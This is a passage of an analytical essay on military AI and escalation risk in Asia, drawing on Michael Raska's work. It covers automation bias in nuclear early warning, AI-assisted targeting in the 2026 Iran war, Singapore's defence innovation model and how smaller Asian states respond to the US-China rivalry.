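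Extra minutes help only if people use them well. Horowitz describes an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its bad advice even when perfectly reliable indicators contradicted it. The experiment suggests that some operators will not try to check the machine even when they can, which adds to Raska's worry that they will be unable to.

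In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer in his position would defer to the software. He expects such overconfidence to be most dangerous early on, when enthusiasm for a technology exceeds its performance. Later, after disappointments, people may trust the technology too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

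Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, also accepts that AI can give leaders a fuller picture sooner, but worries that the faster pace will stop them from considering alternatives (*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, 2026). She points out that Kennedy chose a naval blockade in 1962 because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

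Having less time to decide is only one of the four dangers she identifies. Governments may also fear that AI will expose their hidden missiles and submarines, or that hackers or deepfakes will interfere with nuclear command. They may also fear a rival's AI because they overestimate it. Slowing down machine decisions would do little to ease these fears.

Sethi thinks that nuclear deterrence is partly protected from these risks because no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon on the other side. That should discourage a government from deliberately starting a nuclear war. It offers less protection against the mistake Raska describes, because leaders who wrongly believe that an attack has begun think they are already at war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical of the whole debate and sees "a great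 deal of hype" in claims that military AI could transform deterrence.

### Evidence from the Iran war

The 2026 war in Iran shows how quickly an AI-assisted military can choose targets. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that 1,000 of those strikes came on the first day, and that the AI system was meant to cut the time needed for targeting decisions from days to seconds.

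A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer considering each one, because many work at once and planners usually prepare target lists before a war. CFR's *AI Drones and the War in Iran* records that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American command in the region, said humans made the final decisions to strike. It is unclear from his statement how much checking they did. An opinion article, Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that the number of strikes overwhelms human judgement. It notes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State.

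In the worst known incident, a strike on 28 February hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes how the strike increased worries about AI-supported targeting, but that does not establish that AI selected the school.

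The war therefore supports the middle of Raska's chain, where there is less time to decide and checking becomes harder. It is poor evidence about the end of the chain, because the fighting had already started, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the side with the fast targeting system was much stronger. A crisis between two nuclear powers, each wondering whether the other was about to attack, would be a very different test.

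### Would Raska's remedies work?

Raska makes four recommendations to GC REAIM and others who work on the rules for military AI. One is to teach officers how AI systems fail and how to question their outputs. This training would strengthen the checking that is lost in his chain, but it wouldn't help an officer who has two seconds to respond. There is some evidence for the recommendation, since Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that people who know little about AI are more likely to trust it too much.

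Raska also wants a human to be accountable for every output of these systems, and commanders to be able to override them. Commanders who must answer for a bad strike have a reason to check the target. But they may fear ignoring a warning that turns out to be true, so accountability could also lead them to act too quickly. Being able to override a system helps prevent escalation only if commanders have time to do it.

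Raska's proposal to test systems against deliberate attack and validate their data most directly addresses a step toward escalation, because it makes false data less likely to mislead the systems. But adversaries will look for tricks that the testers missed, and unintentional errors will still get through.

The remaining recommendation is to extend international norms from autonomous weapons to the systems that gather intelligence and support command. It is the only one of the four that could ease the time pressure, because each side hurries partly out of fear of the other. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. This would help after an incident, by making it easier for a government to convince its rival that an accident was an accident. But he expects countries that doubt their ability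 to retaliate to be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches, and automation is most worrying in those countries. Sethi concedes that nobody could verify commitments to keep humans responsible for nuclear decisions.

None of Raska's recommendations would require an armed force to keep orientation under human control or to slow the loop. Sethi goes further on both points and would cut any connection between the nuclear launch command and the systems that give warning or advice, possibly ban AI from drawing up policy options, and give people more opportunity to slow the process at every stage.

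## How do smaller Asian states respond to the rivalry?

In *AI in Defence Strategies of Small States*, Raska notes that some experts foresee a "duopoly" of two AI superpowers, the United States and China, but he expects small and middle powers to find openings too. That would make military AI harder to control than if only the two superpowers could build it. He describes an AI wave in which commercial firms develop much of the technology. A government that cannot afford to design a stealth fighter can still buy a commercial drone and adapt it to one job, such as watching a strait.

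In *Singapore's Next-frontier Defence Innovations*, Raska (2018) argued that Singapore had to find "niche capabilities" of this kind as its force shrank. He thinks small states' armed forces, like those of the great powers, must also learn to manage the technology.

### Reverse asymmetry

Small states tried to compensate for their size long before AI. Raska's book *Military Innovation in Small States: Creating a Reverse Asymmetry* (2015) examines how ideas about the revolution in military affairs spread to such states, using Israel, South Korea and Singapore as cases. Reverse asymmetry means using better technology and better people to make up for smaller numbers.

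The phrase "reverse asymmetry" heads only the Israeli chapter, and Raska had already explained it through Israel in RSIS's *Creating Reverse Asymmetry* (2012). The 1973 Yom Kippur War exposed weaknesses in Israel's forces. By the 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel could combine remotely piloted aircraft, electronic warfare and precision weapons. Its drones tricked Syrian crews into switching on their air-defence radars, so Israeli missiles could home in on the signals. Raska stresses that the Israelis saw these changes as adaptation rather than revolution. He also reports the objection of Israeli traditionalists that better weapons could not force the country's enemies to end the conflict.

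An outnumbered force needs much better fighters to make up the difference. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, every fighter can shoot at every enemy, and a side's strength is the quality of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs fighters nine times as effective to match its enemy. Real battles are more complicated, but the model shows why a small state would want a larger force as well as a better one. Cheap drones could provide the numbers if one soldier can direct ten of them.

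AI may also make reverse asymmetry harder to keep. Syria could not simply buy the technology Israel had in 1982, but Singapore's neighbours can buy AI from much the same commercial market as Singapore. Singapore's advantage would then have to come mostly from its people and organisation.

### What Singapore is adopting

Raska examines Singapore's military AI in a chapter of *The Very Long Game*, edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2024). He argues that Singapore wants AI partly for future military operations, but perhaps more to sustain new technology across its network of soldiers, government agencies and private companies. He calls its method the "Ops-Tech" model, in which people who understand military operations work closely with engineers. He gives examples of the armed forces adopting digitisation, robots and better sensors under a long-term plan called SAF 2040.

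Singapore reorganised its forces before most of these systems were ready. In 2022 it created the Digital and Intelligence Service, with the same status as the army, navy and air force, and made using AI across the armed forces one of its priorities. Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF (2025), said in a speech that planners had asked "not if, but how quickly" AI would enter military operations. During an exercise in 2025, air force programmers used AI-assisted tools to update command software, according to MINDEF (2026). The ministry is also exploring drone swarms and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

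Singapore's government describes the threats in general terms. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, told parliament that Singapore has too few people for a volunteer force and depends on trade that outsiders could disrupt, and that long-standing international norms are weakening. None of this singles out China. A shortage of soldiers would be a reason to buy robots even if the great powers were not rivals.

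Singapore also accepts some limits. Raska writes that its policies on responsible and safe AI shape what the armed forces develop, and the ministry wants AI to augment people rather than replace them. In 2023, Singapore endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These commitments do not show how much a commander would rely on the software in a crisis.

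Raska has done research for the defence ministry, so his favourable account of Ops-Tech needs outside checking. But he has also criticised the system. *Singapore's Next Frontier* (Raska, 2018) suggested that the country's gradual approach had built competence but might have held back ideas from below.

### Learning from Ukraine's drone units

Raska returned to that criticism in an RSIS commentary in August 2025, after Singapore announced that every new recruit would learn to operate drones and defend against them. He called the decision timely but argued that it would not be a "game-changer" on its own.

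Raska's model is a pair of Ukrainian units, the Nemesis Regiment and Magyar's Birds, which recruit gamers and software developers and change their equipment and tactics from day to day. A league table ranks the drone teams, and the best get supplies first. Raska writes that the commander of Magyar's Birds, former grain trader Robert Brovdi, led less than 2% of Ukraine's forces, which accounted for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months. Units that earn supplies by reporting hits have a reason to exaggerate, but the record would be impressive even if it were greatly overstated.

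Raska contrasts this creativity with Russia's reliance on mass production, but he also reports that a volunteer-run group developed Russia's first drone guided by fibre-optic cable, which electronic jamming cannot stop. Good ideas came from outside the hierarchy on both sides, and Russia then built in quantity, which a city-state cannot do.

Raska proposes that Singapore create "innovation battalions", in which engineers and programmers would work beside combat troops. He also wants officers to tolerate failed experiments, and people to rotate between the armed forces and civilian technology firms. But Ukrainian units learn quickly because a real enemy punishes their mistakes within days, and Raska acknowledges that Singapore lacks these wartime conditions. An exercise can reveal that software crashes, but not how a determined opponent would respond to the software.

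Singapore has adopted part of the idea. Chan (2026), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*, described an "innovation ecosystem" for experimenting and putting the results to use. He was answering a member of parliament who had asked how many innovation laboratories the forces have and whether conscripts can work in them. The second question matters to Raska's argument because conscripts and reservists are most likely to bring in fresh civilian skills.

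### Speed at the price of dependence

In October 2026, Raska described defence innovation as caught between defence bureaucracies and technology companies. The bureaucracies avoid risk and hold on to familiar equipment and procedures. The companies work faster, but they have commercial priorities, and governments come to depend on them. Raska wants defence organisations to overcome their resistance to change while keeping the authority to decide what they need and which risks they will accept. Otherwise they may "bolt AI" onto old ways of fighting and do the wrong things more efficiently.

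His argument is about defence institutions in general and uses Western militaries as the example, so applying it to Asia is an inference. Singapore seems exposed to the second force in particular. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter describes Singapore's agreement with the American company Anduril to demonstrate software for autonomous missions with the air force. The French company Mistral is developing AI models with Singapore's defence agencies for tasks such as mission planning (Mistral, 2026).

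Singapore is trying to avoid being tied to one supplier. Its defence technology agency says its AI assistant, Gaia, can switch between language models (Malay Mail, 2025). Switching is much harder for software that controls aircraft, because the air force would have to test everything again and retrain its operators. A supplier or its government could use that difficulty as leverage.

Two of Raska's newspaper articles about Singapore also deal with dependence. *Rethinking Singapore's Defence Innovation in a Multipolar World* (Raska, 2025) treats export controls and growing "techno-nationalism" as a key challenge. *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'* (Raska, 2025) adds long waits for equipment and fragmented suppliers. Commercial AI gives small states more options, but they still depend on the countries where the companies are based.

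### Hedging, balancing or modernisation?

A state hedges when it keeps its options open between rival powers while building its own defences, and balances when it arms or forms alliances against a particular threat. Raska does not use the word "hedging" in the 2012 commentary, the note on small states or the drone commentary, so these texts give no basis for attributing the label to him.

Singapore balances between the United States and China more in its diplomacy than in its choice of software. It lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, and its army has also trained with China's since 2009. In military AI, its prominent foreign partners are American and French. Working with both makes Singapore less dependent on either, but it does not preserve the option of working with China.

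Much of the rest looks like ordinary modernisation. RSIS's *Considerations for the Evolution of Singapore’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes a strategy of specialising in selected areas, working with foreign partners and meeting domestic operational needs. Singapore would have most of those needs even without the US–China rivalry, though the rivalry probably makes them more urgent.

South Korea and Japan are closer to balancing, since both are American allies that arm against identifiable threats. But those threats do not explain why South Korea appears to have adopted military AI faster than Japan. Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, raised this question at the February 2026 workshop that Seow summarised. Both countries have ageing populations, similar regional security problems and doubts about their alliances with the United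 States.

To explain the gap between South Korea and Japan, Waidelich pointed first to South Korea's more centralised defence decisions. South Korea also tries new systems in demonstration units before giving them to the whole force, and sets firmer targets for personnel and capabilities. Japan has concentrated more on pairing crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In discussion, he added that Japanese society is more cautious about military technology, but he did not think history alone explained the gap.

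The country chapters in *The Very Long Game* support much of this. Youngwook Park describes South Korean pilot units and plans for a national defence AI centre, while Motohiro Tsuchiya found that Japan had a tiny budget and no special organisation for defence AI. Still, comparing two countries cannot show which of several explanations is right when all of them predict the same difference. The two countries also face different threats, since North Korean artillery can reach Seoul but not Tokyo.

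Taiwan is better evidence that danger alone does not lead a state to adopt military AI. It faces the most direct threat from China, yet Kitsch Liao's chapter in the same book describes fragmented programmes and a defence establishment cut off from the island's excellent civilian technology sector. The AI in service was mostly medical training devices and software for predicting when equipment would need repair. This supports Raska's emphasis on institutions, and it also suggests that a country's AI projects are a poor measure of how threatened it feels.

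Southeast Asian governments have less freedom to choose. Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026), in *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, argue that reliance on American and Chinese technology leaves them less room to hedge. A government may buy a surveillance system to become more independent, then find that it needs the supplier for repairs, software updates and data management. The paper contrasts the Philippines, which has expanded AI-enabled maritime surveillance with American support, with Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, which have large gaps in their digital defences.

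Their warning about dependence is persuasive, but their claim that AI is feeding an "action reaction cycle" is weaker because they analysed policy documents and reports using structural realism, a theory that already predicts rivals will respond to each other's power.

### Stronger defences and more chances for error

Drones can strengthen a small state's deterrence. Surveillance drones could spot an invasion fleet early, and armed drone boats could sink some of it. An attacker would expect higher losses, but neither system would threaten its nuclear forces or give it much reason to strike first. By contrast, software that helped South Korea's Kill Chain find North Korean missile launchers would give Pyongyang more reason to fire early.

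More users also mean more chances for a mistake. Six governments have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. If two of them run autonomous patrols, only one pair of forces can misread each other's machines. If all six do, there are 15 such pairs, or 21 with the United States. Most of these pairs are unlikely to fight, so the count overstates the danger. But the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, so a Philippine mistake could draw it into a conflict.

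Aman and colleagues worry that AI will misclassify routine manoeuvres as hostile. The risk is real, but an incident involving a drone can be easier to contain than one involving a crew. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines. Nobody died, and China returned the drone five days later. The danger grows if a machine can shoot back, or if a government mistakes the loss of a drone for the start of an attack.

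In the drone commentary, Raska suggests that Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service develop deception operations and "cognitive overload attacks" that could disrupt an enemy's decisions before a conflict begins. These might discourage an attack by making the enemy doubt its information. But they could also create the digital fog of war he had warned about four months earlier, which would be risky in a crisis where Singapore needed the other side to understand that it did not intend to fight.

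Regional rules offer little protection so far. In February 2025, defence ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a joint statement on AI, but Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security* points out that it is voluntary and leaves open how compliance would be verified. According to Aman and colleagues, Singapore has pressed for more practical steps, including joint exercises and crisis communication channels. A channel for telling a neighbour that a drone has malfunctioned would be a modest start, and states could use it without revealing how the drone works.
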